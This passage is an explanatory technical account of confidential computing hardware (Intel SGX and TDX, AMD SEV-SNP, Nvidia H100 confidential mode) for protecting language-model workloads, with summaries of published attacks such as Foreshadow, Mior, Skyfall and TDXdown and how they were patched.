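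Intel's update to its microcode, the processor's built-in control code, empties the L1 cache whenever a core leaves an enclave. Attestation also began to report whether hyper-threading was on, because hyper-threading lets two programs run on a core at once and share its L1 cache. Intel gave patched machines new attestation keys so that users could tell them from unpatched ones. Later processors fixed the flaw in hardware.

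**ÆPIC Leak.** ÆPIC Leak (2022) read enclave data directly, without relying on speculative execution or timing. Each processor core has an interrupt controller with registers that software can read like memory. Only four bytes in every 16 of that area have a defined meaning. On affected chips, which included the first servers with Scalable SGX, reading the other bytes returned data left over in a buffer between the caches, and some of it belonged to enclaves. The researchers recovered encryption keys and the key that protects SGX's attestation secrets. Only an administrator can read those registers, which would make the flaw almost harmless on an ordinary computer, but SGX is supposed to protect enclaves from administrators too. Intel issued microcode that clears the buffer.

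Downfall (2023) exploited "gather", an instruction that collects values scattered across memory. During speculation, the instruction could leak data that another program, including an enclave, had left in an internal buffer. Intel's microcode blocks the leak, but Intel warned that some programs that use gather heavily could lose up to half their speed.

Flaws have continued to appear. Intel (2025) gave a high severity rating to a memory bug in some Xeon 6 processors that could give an attacker extra privileges when SGX or TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines, was in use. Microcode fixes this bug too. A researcher later reported finding a key that decrypts the SGX key of individual chips in Gemini Lake, a low-cost PC line. Intel (2026) responded that no other platforms were affected. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists the flaws that affect each processor.

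Two years before Foreshadow, Costan and Devadas concluded that a security-conscious developer "cannot in good conscience rely on SGX for secure remote computation". Intel has described SGX as the most researched, updated and deployed confidential computing technology in the data centre. Both can be true, because much of that research involved breaking SGX and many of the updates repaired it. But a patched machine is only safe from flaws that someone has already reported, and Foreshadow and ÆPIC Leak both exposed the keys that attestation depends on.

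### What SGX could do for machine learning

SGX suited small jobs that involved valuable secrets. An enclave could hold a signing key, or release the key to a database after checking who was asking. The messaging service Signal has used SGX since 2017 to find which of a user's contacts also use Signal, without revealing the address book to Signal. Small machine-learning models, such as a classifier of a few megabytes, also fitted in an enclave.

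Developers had two ways to get a program into an enclave. The first was to split the program and move only the sensitive functions inside. According to the programming tutorial *Enclave lifecycle*, Intel's development kit generates a pair of proxy functions for each call across the boundary. The program calls the proxy outside the enclave, which calls the one inside, which calls the real function. Each crossing takes thousands of processor cycles, so a good split requires few crossings. The enclave also has to check every address the outside program gives it, or an attacker can trick it into overwriting its own memory, much as the Boomerang attacks tricked TrustZone's applications.

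The other way was to wrap the whole program in a library operating system, which runs inside the enclave and handles most of the requests the program would normally send to Linux. Gramine, developed by Intel and others, "emulates the Linux kernel" so that unmodified programs can run, according to Intel's *Vision Keynote Day 2 Live Blog*. A developer could put Python and a machine-learning framework into an enclave without rewriting them. But this brings hundreds of thousands of lines of code back into the trusted computing base, and keeping that base small was the main reason for choosing SGX.

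Language models were too large for the original version of SGX. Llama-3-8B needs 16 GB, about 170 times the usable protected memory. Generating one token uses nearly all of a model's weights, so the operating system would have to load almost four million pages into protected memory per token. Scalable SGX removed this limit, and a model of that size fits easily into 512 GB. The model still has to run on the processor's cores, because SGX keeps devices out of enclave memory and GPUs had no enclaves to receive the data.

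Tramèr and Boneh's *Slalom* (2019) offers a partial way around this. Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying inputs by fixed weights, and an enclave can disguise the inputs and send that work to an ordinary GPU. Suppose the weight is 3 and the secret input is 5. The enclave picks a random number, say 7, and computes 3 × 7 = 21 in advance. It sends the GPU 5 + 7 = 12, gets back 3 × 12 = 36, and subtracts 21 to get 15, which is 3 × 5. The GPU never receives the 5. The real system does this with large blocks of numbers and wraps them around at a fixed limit, so the disguised values reveal nothing about the inputs. The enclave checks the GPU's results with a quick random test.

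On common image-recognition networks, *Slalom* was 4 to 11 times as fast as running everything in the enclave. However, the GPU's owner can see the weights, so the method protects the hospital but not the model's developer. It also works poorly for language models, because their attention layers multiply two sets of numbers that both come from the prompt, so the enclave has no fixed weights with which to prepare the correction.

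### Withdrawal

Intel dropped SGX from its consumer processors first, starting with the 11th generation of Core chips. As a result, new PCs could no longer play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, because the copy protection needed an enclave. According to Intel's *SGX Attestation Service Utilizing EPID*, the company shut down its original attestation service for older chips on 2 April 2025, and many of the products that relied on it were past their servicing dates.

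For a while, SGX seemed likely to stay on Intel's server processors. Intel told customers in a support note that it had no plans to drop SGX from Xeon Scalable processors. When Intel launched its fourth-generation Xeons with TDX, SecurityWeek reported that TDX was not a replacement for SGX.

Intel reversed this position on 9 October 2026, as Benchmark.pl reported that day in *Intel mówi "dość”. Ta technologia przechodzi na emeryturę* (2026). The Xeon line code-named Diamond Rapids will be the last with SGX. Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s and concentrate on TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Diamond Rapids is not yet on sale. Roach saw it running in a partner's server in November and expects it to launch in 2027 (*Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo*, 2026).

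Antipov's *Конец эпохи SGX* (2026), in Russian, gives the fullest account of the reasons. He sees the effort of adopting SGX as its main problem. Adapting one small, critical component is reasonable, but a cloud company with thousands of virtual machines wants to run its customers' software as it is. TDX protects a whole virtual machine without extensive rewriting. He says one of Intel's chief arguments is the spread of TDX among cloud companies, including Microsoft, Google and Alibaba. Intel is also working with Nvidia to coordinate the protection of processors and GPUs for large language models. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) interprets the decision as an implicit admission, after nine years, that AMD had made the better choice for hosting companies by protecting whole virtual machines from the start.

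SGX has no direct successor for customers who chose it for its small trusted computing base. A confidential virtual machine contains a complete operating system, and Antipov warns that organisations that use enclaves to verify particular pieces of software will have to redesign their protection. Intel has published a guide to moving to TDX and confidential containers. Intel also has to move its own code off SGX, because on current Xeons an SGX enclave signs the attestation reports for TDX.

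## Confidential virtual machines: Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP

A confidential virtual machine (confidential VM) is a whole virtual machine, with its own operating system, that the chip protects from the host running it. AMD introduced its version, SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging), in its EPYC server processors in 2021. Intel followed with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) in Xeon servers in 2023. The developer of the hospital's summarising service can install Linux, Python and a model server in either one, as on any rented machine, without splitting the program or wrapping it in a library operating system.

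GPUs were another reason for the industry to move from SGX enclaves to confidential VMs. A GPU needs a driver in the operating system's kernel to set up the device and give it the memory addresses of its work. An SGX enclave is only part of an application, and the kernel beneath it belongs to the untrusted host. A confidential VM has its own kernel inside the boundary, so the host can assign it a physical GPU and the VM can configure the device itself. Nvidia's confidential mode cannot operate on its own and has to be combined with a protected VM on the processor side (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*).

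In return, the customer has to trust much more software. Intel's *Trust Domain Extension Linux Guest Kernel Security Specification* counts everything running inside the VM as part of the trusted computing base, alongside the processor and Intel's TDX software. The Linux kernel alone has about 40 million lines of source code, although most are drivers that a given VM never loads. An attacker who finds a usable bug in that kernel can get the hospital's records without breaking the hardware. Gu and colleagues point out that such an attacker also defeats the GPU's protection, because the VM holds the data before it goes to the GPU.

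### How TDX takes memory away from the hypervisor

On an ordinary server, the hypervisor saves and restores a VM's registers and manages the tables that assign memory to it, and either job lets the hypervisor read the VM's data. TDX gives both jobs to the TDX module, which is software that Intel writes and signs. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* describes the module as sitting between the host and the guest. The module runs on the main processor cores in a separate mode called SEAM, and in a range of memory that the hypervisor, attached devices and the machine's firmware cannot access.

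The hypervisor still controls when a VM runs and how much memory it gets, but only through calls to the module. To create a VM, it passes the module a list of settings, including whether debugging is allowed. *Intel TDX Module ABI*, a set of notes on these calls, explains that the module locks the settings that attestation will later report. They include three identifiers that let a remote user determine who built the VM, who owns it and how the owner configured it. The module also measures the VM's initial contents. Whenever the VM stops, for instance because of an interrupt, the module saves its register values in protected memory and clears the registers before the hypervisor resumes.

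The processor generates a random encryption key for each confidential VM. The encryption engine in the memory controller keeps the keys in an internal table, and software refers to a key only by its number. Each memory request carries that number in the upper bits of the physical address. The processor reserves some numbers for confidential VMs and lets only the module and the VMs it runs use them. If the hypervisor puts a reserved number into its own page tables, the processor raises a fault.

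**Secure page tables.** A second set of page tables translates a VM's addresses into real locations in memory. TDX keeps a separate set for private memory to stop the hypervisor from swapping entries, as a hostile operating system could try with SGX. This set is encrypted with the VM's key, and only the module can change it. When the VM needs another page, the hypervisor offers a free one. The module checks its own record of all pages to make sure the page is not in use, then adds the translation. A running VM also has to accept a new page before using it, so the hypervisor cannot replace a page that holds data with an empty one undetected.

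The VM also needs to share some memory with the host, such as buffers for network traffic. One bit in each of the VM's addresses marks the page as private or shared. The hypervisor maps shared pages through its ordinary page tables, so the VM has to encrypt anything sensitive before putting it there. Two newer features, Intel's TDX Connect and AMD's SEV-TIO, let an approved device access private memory directly.

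### Logical and cryptographic integrity

TDX has two modes for detecting changes to private memory. In logical integrity mode, the memory stores one extra bit with each 64-byte line. The memory controller sets the bit when a confidential VM or the module writes the line, and clears it when anything else writes it. If the hypervisor reads a line whose bit is set, it gets a fixed value instead of the encrypted data. If the VM reads a private line whose bit has been cleared, the processor reports an error.

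This protects against host software, which cannot set the bit. But someone with access to the memory modules can change the data and the bit together. The security company enclaive notes in its documentation that such an attacker can roll individual lines back to earlier contents.

In cryptographic integrity mode, the controller uses a secret key to compute a 28-bit authentication tag for each line, and it checks the tag on every read. An attacker who changes the data and guesses the tag has about a one in 268 million chance of being right, and a wrong guess causes an error. The tag fits into spare bits that server memory already has for error correction, so it takes up no extra space. According to Intel (2026), a machine runs in logical mode if it uses the encryption engine only for encryption, and in cryptographic mode if it also uses the engine's integrity function.

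Neither mode provides freshness. TDX lacks the counters of the first SGX memory encryption engine, so an attacker can put back an old line of memory with its old tag and it will pass the check. SEV-SNP has the same gap. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) exploited it on both TDX and SEV-SNP in *DDRop*, using a board attached to the memory.

### How SEV-SNP checks who owns a page

AMD offered encrypted VMs before Intel did. Its first version, SEV, appeared in 2016 and encrypted only memory. SEV-ES also encrypted the registers. Under these versions, a hypervisor could no longer read a VM, but it could still move or replace encrypted pages. *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) says SEV and SEV-ES are widely considered "insecure-by-design" for this reason. SEV-SNP added integrity protection.

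AMD relies on a separate security processor on the same chip, much as Apple does with the Secure Enclave, whereas Intel relies on a module running on the main cores. AMD has called this processor the Platform Security Processor (PSP) and now prefers AMD Secure Processor. It creates a key for each VM and loads it into the memory controller, measures the VM's initial contents and signs its attestation reports. It also keeps a protected page for each VM with the measurement and the owner's policy, which includes settings such as whether anyone may debug the VM.

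The Reverse Map Table (RMP) records the owner of each page of memory. The machine has one RMP, with 16 bytes for every 4-kilobyte page, so a server with a terabyte of memory has a 4-gigabyte RMP. Each entry gives the page's owner, the address at which the page must be mapped for that owner, and whether the owner has accepted it. Unlike in TDX, the hypervisor still manages the page tables, but the processor checks their translations against the RMP. SGX used the same approach for enclave pages.

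An RMP of several gigabytes does not fit on the chip, so it sits in ordinary memory, where the hypervisor could rewrite it. AMD prevents this by marking the table's own pages as off limits in the table itself. But this protection does not work until those entries have been written, a problem that Schlüter and Shinde (2025) call a "Catch-22" in *RMPocalypse*. AMD therefore has the security processor fill in the table while the machine is starting SEV-SNP. Several of the attacks below target that step.

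### A hostile write, followed through both designs

Suppose the hospital's record is in a confidential VM's memory, and an attacker who controls the hypervisor wants to overwrite the line about a penicillin allergy. The attacker knows which physical page holds the line, because the hypervisor supplied that page. The attacker adds the page to the hypervisor's page tables and writes to it.

On a machine with TDX, the write succeeds. The request carries the hypervisor's key number because the hypervisor cannot use the VM's, so the memory controller encrypts the new data with the wrong key. It also clears the ownership bit, and the line's original contents are lost. When the VM next reads the line, the bit is wrong, and in cryptographic mode so is the tag, so the processor marks the line as poisoned and does not give the VM the data. According to *KVM: unmap guest memory using poisoned pages*,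 a message on the Linux kernel mailing list, the core then either raises an error that software can handle or shuts down completely. The hospital may therefore lose its session, but it does not receive a summary with the allergy missing.

On a machine with SEV-SNP, the core looks up the page in the RMP before writing to it. The entry lists the VM as the owner, so the core raises a page fault instead of writing. The record stays intact, and the VM keeps running normally.

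If the hypervisor tries to read the line, TDX returns the fixed value. SEV-SNP by default lets the hypervisor read the encrypted bytes, because the RMP check covers its writes but not its reads. As with Scalable SGX, identical data at one address always gives identical ciphertext, so a hypervisor can watch a location that holds a yes-or-no value and tell when it changes. AMD's optional ciphertext hiding feature prevents the hypervisor from seeing the ciphertext.

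The hypervisor could also leave the record unchanged and redirect the VM's address to a page with different contents. TDX prevents this because only the module can change the secure page tables. With SEV-SNP, the hypervisor can change its own table, but the RMP lists a different address for the substitute page, so the VM's next access causes a fault. If the hypervisor updates the RMP entry to match with AMD's page-assignment instruction, the processor clears the mark that shows the VM has accepted the page, and the VM gets an exception when it accesses the page.

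### Mior: start-up with half a table

All of these checks on AMD machines assume that the RMP is complete. *Mior* (2026), an attack from ETH Zurich presented at the CCS security conference, leaves part of it empty. It works through the Infinity Fabric, the network inside an AMD chip that carries requests between the cores, the security processor, the memory and attached devices. The fabric has routing settings that determine where a request for a given address ends up. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) sets out what the team did:

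1. They altered the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine, so that it left the routing settings unlocked.
2. They changed the routing so that some of the security processor's writes went to the memory of a graphics card they controlled.
3. The security processor filled in the RMP. The team believes that it also reads the values back to check them, and the card could return what it had received. Start-up finished without an error.
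4. Part of the real RMP was still uninitialised, including the entry that protects the table itself, so the hypervisor could now rewrite it.
5. The hypervisor switched on debugging for a VM whose owner had forbidden it, and used the security processor's own debug commands to read and change the VM's memory.

The attack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. Ciphertext hiding did not prevent it because the debug commands decrypt the data before returning it. The researchers also started a malicious VM and overwrote its recorded measurement with one taken from a harmless VM, so its attestation reports described the harmless software. A hospital that checked such a report would have sent its records to the malicious VM.

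The machine's owner controls the BIOS, and AMD's threat model explicitly treats the BIOS as untrusted. An AI server also comes with graphics cards installed. An outsider who has only stolen an administrator's password may find the BIOS harder to change, so the threat from Mior comes mostly from the cloud company itself or from someone who has compromised its firmware.

The researchers ran Mior only on AMD's EPYC 9135, a Zen 5 chip. They suspect that Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips are affected too, but had no setup that let them change the BIOS on those.

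Mior is the latest of several similar attacks from ETH Zurich. RMPocalypse, published in October 2025, needed a single eight-byte write to the RMP during set-up and affected every processor generation with SEV-SNP. *Fabricked* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) rerouted the security processor's writes so that they never reached memory. *BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) changed the addresses of internal devices, such as the power management unit, and made the security processor write values the attacker had chosen.

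Staleus needs only a hypervisor, with no change to the BIOS. Normally, when the security processor reads memory, the fabric first checks the cores' caches for a newer copy. Schlüter and Shinde found a setting that lets the hypervisor turn this check off. The security processor then reads outdated data from memory, and when it writes, a core can later overwrite the result by emptying its cache. The researchers used this to forge the page that holds the VM's policy and switch on debugging. The attack worked every time on the Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips they tested.

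These five attacks appeared within about 13 months, and each has a different cause, so fixing one did not prevent the next. Mior worked on firmware from before and after the fix for Fabricked. The attacks all exploit the same weakness in AMD's design, in which the security processor keeps its most important tables in memory that it reaches through a network the host can reconfigure. Schlüter and Shinde say that Staleus does not apply to TDX because Intel does not use a co-processor as its root of trust.

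### Skyfall: data left in the cache

*SKYFALL*, from ETH Zurich and Google, became public in November 2026 as CVE-2026-40671. It reads unencrypted data that a VM has left in a core's L1 cache, without attacking the RMP.

An L1 cache is divided into sets, each with several slots called ways. An address determines the set, but the data can be in any of its ways, and checking them all takes time. AMD's processors predict the way from a short hash of the address, called a micro-tag, and check the full address afterwards. Two addresses can have the same micro-tag, so when an attacker reads from their own address, the processor can briefly load a secret stored at another. It discards the secret once the full check fails, but timing measurements can still reveal it, as with Foreshadow.

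AMD disclosed this kind of leak in July 2025 as Transient Scheduler Attacks (TSA), which affect Zen 3 and Zen 4, and added steps that clear leftover data. Skyfall found two gaps. The processor also computes micro-tags for physical and internal addresses, which the earlier research had not covered. When a hypervisor deliberately makes a VM fail to start, the processor skips the usual clean-up, even though it has already loaded part of the VM's saved state into the cache.

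The researchers used this method to recover a VM's saved registers, which contained a disk-encryption key. For that test, they had changed the VM's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. A real attacker cannot change the kernel, but could use SEV-Step, a tool that interrupts a VM after each instruction, and wait for the key to appear. Skyfall can read the VM's memory only to a limited extent, so it gives an attacker much less than Mior does, although a single key may be enough to open the hospital's disk. The same method also exposed AMD's decrypted microcode updates and the protected memory of System Management Mode, a highly privileged mode for firmware.

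### Attacks on TDX

Stopping a VM after every instruction, as SEV-Step does, lets an attacker see which branch a program takes at each decision. Intel built a defence against this into the TDX module. The module measures how long the VM ran before each interrupt, and if the time is suspiciously short, it lets the VM run a small random number of more instructions before returning control to the hypervisor.

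In *TDXdown* (2024), Wilke and colleagues got around the defence in two ways. The first was to slow the processor's clock so far that a single instruction took as long as the module expected many to take. The module then did not detect the hypervisor stepping through the VM. The second method works with the defence switched on. While the module runs those extra instructions, the hypervisor can count them by watching the cache. The counts reveal small differences in how some cryptographic libraries choose the random number used in each digital signature, and with enough signatures an attacker can calculate the private key.

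Intel fixed the time measurement in a new version of the module. For the counting attack, it referred developers to its general advice to write code whose execution path does not depend on secrets. *TDXploit* (2025), by Rauscher and colleagues, then showed new ways to single-step a TDX VM and combined them with cache attacks.

TDX's software has had bugs as well. Google (2023) reviewed the design with Intel before TDX's general release and confirmed ten security problems, which Intel fixed. On 10 November 2026 Intel disclosed a critical flaw in the Migration Trust Domain, a helper VM that moves confidential VMs from one server to another. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-44685* (2026) lists it as an authentication bypass by spoofing, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. The helper on the first server is supposed to authenticate the one on the second before sending it the key to the VM's memory. A VM can be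 moved only if its owner created it as migratable, so cautious customers can avoid the helper.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | What leaks | Affected processors | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and BIOS | All of a VM's memory; forged reports | AMD Zen 3, 4 and 5 | Platform firmware, November and December 2025 |
| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and a plug-in card | All of a VM's memory; forged reports | Shown on AMD Zen 5; Zen 3 and 4 suspected | Security-processor firmware, August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |
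| Skyfall | Hypervisor | Registers, including keys; a little memory | AMD EPYC; the underlying TSA flaws affect Zen 3 and 4 | Microcode, August 2026; platform firmware planned for November |
| TDXdown | Hypervisor | The program's path, and from it signing keys | Intel Xeons with TDX | New TDX module; careful code in the VM |

TDX has held up better than SEV-SNP against published software attacks. The best-known attacks on TDX track a program's execution path and extract particular keys, while attacks on AMD's design have repeatedly given the host full access to a VM's memory. Gu and colleagues cite eight papers on flaws in SEV-SNP and four on TDX. But SEV-SNP went on sale about two years before TDX, so researchers have had longer to study it, and the migration flaw suggests that serious bugs in TDX remain to be found.

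### What it takes to patch a confidential VM

A hospital that rents a confidential VM cannot update the processor's firmware to fix a known flaw, as the owner of an ordinary computer can. The server maker builds AMD's or Intel's new firmware into a BIOS update, which is then installed by the cloud company, the party the hospital wants protection from. If the cloud company keeps a vulnerable version, the hospital can only detect this by checking the version and withhold its data.

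Each fix therefore comes with a new version number, which the processor includes in its attestation reports. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), the bulletin on Fabricked, lists the lowest safe number for each series. An EPYC 9005 has to report SEV-SNP firmware version 5 or higher, and an EPYC 9004 has to report hexadecimal 1C (28 in decimal) or higher. If the hospital's server is an EPYC 9005 that reports version 4, the hospital's software should refuse to send the record, even if the VM's measurement is correct.

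Microcode has its own version number. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* covers StackWarp, a flaw that let a hypervisor shift the stack pointer, which a program in a VM uses to find its data and return addresses. With the fix, the minimum microcode version is hexadecimal 4E for some EPYC 9005 chips and 51 for others. Customers need a list of minimum versions for every processor they might rent, and have to raise them after each new bulletin.

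AMD's chips prevent old firmware from reporting a newer version number by deriving the key that signs the reports partly from the version. Firmware with version 4, for example, cannot produce a signature for version 5. In the published tests, Mior falsified the VM's measurement but did not change the version. Requiring the repaired version should therefore protect a customer from Mior, but checking only the measurement does not.

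A host can also return to a vulnerable firmware version after a check. AMD (2026) disclosed a flaw in February 2026 that could let an administrator downgrade the SEV firmware. A month-old attestation report therefore doesn't show what the machine is running today, so customers have to request a new one before each release of secrets.

If the hospital raises the minimum too early, its own service stops on every server that lacks the update. AMD delivered its fixes for Fabricked in November and December 2025 and did not publish the flaw until 14 April 2026, which gave cloud companies roughly four months to install them. They had less time with Mior, which became public in the week of 13 November 2026, when the platform firmware was still due in December. Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, reports that some fixes were also pending or unavailable when Intel and AMD disclosed more than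 200 vulnerabilities that month.

Severity scores are a poor guide to which fixes are urgent. AMD's bulletin gives Fabricked 5.9 out of 10, a medium rating, although the attack lets someone read and change an entire VM. The score is lower because the attacker needs administrator rights, but confidential computing assumes the attacker already has them.

Chip makers do not plan to patch some leaks. Researchers showed that a hypervisor can spy on SEV-SNP VMs through features meant to divide cache space and memory bandwidth fairly among customers. AMD replies in *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* that these techniques fall outside its published threat model. The hospital cannot check a version number to confirm that such a leak is closed, so the software inside the VM has to protect against it.

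## Confidential mode on the Nvidia H100

A language model does nearly all of its arithmetic on the GPU, so the confidential VM has to send the hospital's record there as tokens, and the developer's weights have to go there too. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU from its Hopper generation, was the first on the market that could receive both without exposing them to the host. Nvidia opened this confidential mode to early testers in July 2023 and released it formally in February 2024. In the release notes, Nvidia (2024) promised confidentiality only up to the limits of AES-GCM, the encryption standard the mode relies on.

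### Why a GPU cannot simply join the VM

GPUs normally fetch their own data from main memory over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and the devices plugged into a server. With a confidential VM, the processor lets a device reach only the pages that the VM has marked as shared, and it encrypts the private pages with a key that the GPU doesn't have. This restriction also protects the VM from a malicious GPU, according to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023).

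The rule causes little trouble for network cards and disks, because they only carry or store data. The VM can encrypt a file and put it in a shared page for the disk to save. But a GPU has to multiply the numbers it receives, so it needs a key to decrypt them and memory the host cannot access. The data also has to cross the PCIe wiring, where a technician can record it with a bus analyser, a common tool for testing hardware.

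Two research designs preceded the H100's confidential mode. Graviton (2018) changed the part of the GPU that processes commands, and HIX (2019) changed the connection between the processor and its devices. Gu and colleagues note that the Graviton team could only emulate its hardware and that HIX did not cover physical attacks on the wiring or the GPU's memory.

Microsoft, where Graviton originated, then worked with Nvidia on a partial version for the A100, the GPU before the H100. This version set aside a protected region of GPU memory and let only encrypted traffic in and out. Nvidia's engineers adapted the idea from copy protection for films, which already stopped other parts of the chip from copying decoded video out of memory. The A100 version could keep data secret, and the H100 added secrecy for code and protection against an attacker altering the data or code.

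### From power-on to a shared secret

Three small control processors on the H100 chip do most of the security work:

- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) is the GPU's root of trust. It starts from unchangeable code as soon as the GPU has power, and it checks the firmware that runs next.
- The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU and takes commands from Nvidia's driver in the VM. It also agrees on encryption keys with that driver.
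- The Secure Processor (SEC2) checks and decrypts commands, and wipes memory that a program has finished with. It can decrypt data but cannot encrypt it.

Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud (2023), in *Hopper Confidential Computing*, describe the start-up sequence, and the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* adds detail on the firmware checks:

1. The hypervisor writes the chosen mode to a small memory chip attached to the GPU, then resets the GPU. The mode cannot change without a reset.
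2. The FSP starts. On some boards, a separate security chip checks the FSP's firmware first, and the FSP's own boot code then checks it again.
3. Firmware wipes the GPU's memory and registers, sets up a firewall against the host, and only then switches on the PCIe connection. Nobody can read what an earlier customer left behind, because the memory stays locked until the wipe is complete.
4. Nvidia's driver, which runs inside the confidential VM, tells the FSP where to find the first piece of GSP firmware and supplies its hash and signature. The FSP copies that piece, checks Nvidia's signature and starts it. The first piece then copies, checks and starts the main GSP firmware.
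5. The driver and the GSP agree on a shared secret.
6. Software in the VM checks the GPU's certificate and signed report, a process covered under remote attestation below. The driver accepts no work until that software, or the user, marks the GPU as ready.

The firmware images pass through unprotected memory in step 4, so the host can alter them, but an altered image fails the signature check. Each image is also copied before the check, so the host cannot swap it between the check and the start.

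The untrusted hypervisor chooses the mode, so a customer has to confirm the choice in the GPU's signed report. Besides on and off, the H100 has a development mode that turns on performance counters. Programmers use these counters to find slow code, but an attacker could use them to infer what a program is doing. Nvidia's accounts of this mode differ. Nertney says it keeps full protection apart from the counters, while Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list its protections as off. A hospital should refuse it either way. Nvidia (2025) warns that a GPU in development mode counts as ready before anyone has checked it, although its report will fail the check.

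Outsiders also can't be certain which control processor does which job. In a developer-forum thread on the root of trust and SEC2, an Nvidia engineer said that the order of trust is external chip, FSP, GSP and SEC2, and that the GSP signs reports. But Gu and colleagues, working partly from Nvidia's patents, say SEC2 signs them. When another user asked in the thread *About CE and SEC2* how SEC2 and the GPU's copying circuits work, Nvidia replied that these were internal names that it did not document further. A customer has to trust all three processors anyway, so the division of labour doesn't affect security as long as they all behave correctly.

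The driver and the GSP agree on the shared secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which works even if an eavesdropper reads every message. A toy version uses remainders after division by 23. The driver picks the secret number 6 and sends the remainder of 5<sup>6</sup>, which is 8. The GSP picks 15 and sends the remainder of 5<sup>15</sup>, which is 19. The driver then raises 19 to the power of 6, the GSP raises 8 to the power of 15, and both get a remainder of 2, which is the shared secret. The host has seen 8 and 19 but neither secret number, and with numbers as large as the real ones, it cannot feasibly work out the shared secret.

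A host that relays the messages could still pose as the GPU and run a separate exchange with each side. The certificate and report prevent this by tying the exchange to a genuine Nvidia GPU.

Both sides then derive their session keys from the secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys on an H100. Most belong to the copy engines, the circuits that move large blocks of data between main memory and the GPU.

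| Part of the GPU | What the keys protect | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | Commands and replies (2), memory transfers (2), reports of memory errors (2) | 6 |
| SEC2 | Data and commands from applications (2), from the kernel's drivers (2), and for wiping memory (2) | 6 |
| Copy engines | On each of eight engines, one key per direction for applications and one per direction for the kernel's drivers | 32 |

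Separate keys for each direction prevent the host from sending a VM's message back to the VM as if it came from the GPU. The keys last only one session. If the driver shuts down, they are lost, and the GPU accepts no new session until a reset has wiped it. Nertney therefore tells developers to run a small background program that keeps the driver loaded while the GPU is idle.

### What the firewall blocks

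On an ordinary server, the host can control a GPU through addresses that map to the GPU's memory and to its registers, which hold settings and status information. Confidential mode blocks the host from the protected part of GPU memory and from most of the registers.

Gu and colleagues measured the effect of confidential mode by reading the GPU's entire 16-megabyte register range four bytes at a time, which takes about 4.2 million reads. With the mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a nonzero value and 80.25% returned an error. With it on, 99.78% returned zero and 0.19% returned an error. The number of reads that returned a nonzero value fell from about 333,000 to 1,042.

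The zeros also hide the layout, because an attacker cannot tell a blocked register from an unused address. Nvidia leaves some registers open so the host can still manage the GPU, for example by resetting it. But the company does not publish what the registers do, and Gu and colleagues ask it to explain the 1,042 that remain visible. Their scan only read the registers, so it does not show whether the host can still change any of them.

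Confidential mode also restricts the server's management computer, a small computer with its own network connection that lets technicians update firmware or control the power remotely. The management computer gets only anonymous information about the GPU's health. The GPU also disables its hardware debugging port and performance counters, and a second firewall blocks other GPUs connected over NVLink, Nvidia's fast direct link between GPUs.

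Other rules prevent data from leaving. Most of the GPU's memory forms the compute protected region, where the model runs. The compute engines, which do the arithmetic, cannot read or write anything outside it. The copy engines can, but their hardware encrypts whatever they move out. A faulty or malicious GPU program therefore can't just write the hospital's record where the host can read it. The small part of GPU memory outside the region holds only encrypted commands and encrypted data on its way between GPUs.

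### One prompt, there and back

Suppose the hospital's record comes to 1,000 tokens. The model server in the VM has decrypted the request and stored each token as a four-byte number, so 4,000 bytes have to get from the VM's private memory to the GPU. Nvidia's white papers and talks describe this route:

1. The model server asks CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on GPUs, to copy the tokens. Nvidia's driver inside the VM encrypts them with AES-GCM, using the key for traffic to the GPU and the current value of a counter, say 41. It also computes an authentication tag.
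2. The driver writes the encrypted tokens and the tag to the bounce buffer, an area of shared memory. The host can read this buffer but finds only ciphertext there.
3. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the data over PCIe. With its own copy of the key and its own counter, which is also at 41, it checks the tag and decrypts the tokens into the protected region. Both sides then move on to 42.
4. The VM sends the commands that start the model, which are protected too. The compute engines process the tokens with the model's weights and build up the KV cache, all unencrypted inside the protected region.
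5. When the first token of the summary is ready, a copy engine encrypts it with the key for the opposite direction, using that direction's own counter, and writes it to the bounce buffer.
6. The driver checks the tag and decrypts the token into the VM's private memory. Once the summary is complete, the model server encrypts it for the hospital.

The weights travelled to the GPU by the same route when the service started.

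In AES-GCM, the counter value is called the initialisation vector and is 96 bits long. It changes with every message, so the same record sent twice gives two unrelated ciphertexts, a safeguard that SEV-SNP's memory encryption lacks.

The counter also prevents replay. Suppose the host saves message 41, which contains another patient's record, and puts it back in the bounce buffer when message 57 is due. The GPU never takes the counter value from the message, so it checks the tag using 57. The check fails, and the old record does not enter the new request. Changing a single bit of a message also makes the check fail.

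AES-GCM becomes unsafe if two messages ever share both a key and a counter value, because an attacker can combine the two ciphertexts to cancel out the encryption and learn where the messages differ. Nvidia's software therefore replaces the keys from time to time. Nvidia warns in its 2025 release notes that transfers fail once the counter values run out, and it recommends frequent key changes. Presumably only part of the 96-bit value counts messages, since a full 96-bit counter would last for trillions of years at a billion messages per second.

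Commands need as much protection as data, because a host that could rewrite them could make the GPU process the wrong memory. Normally, the driver puts lists of commands in main memory and the GPU fetches them. In confidential mode, the lists must be in the protected region before the GPU runs them, and the driver cannot write to that region directly.

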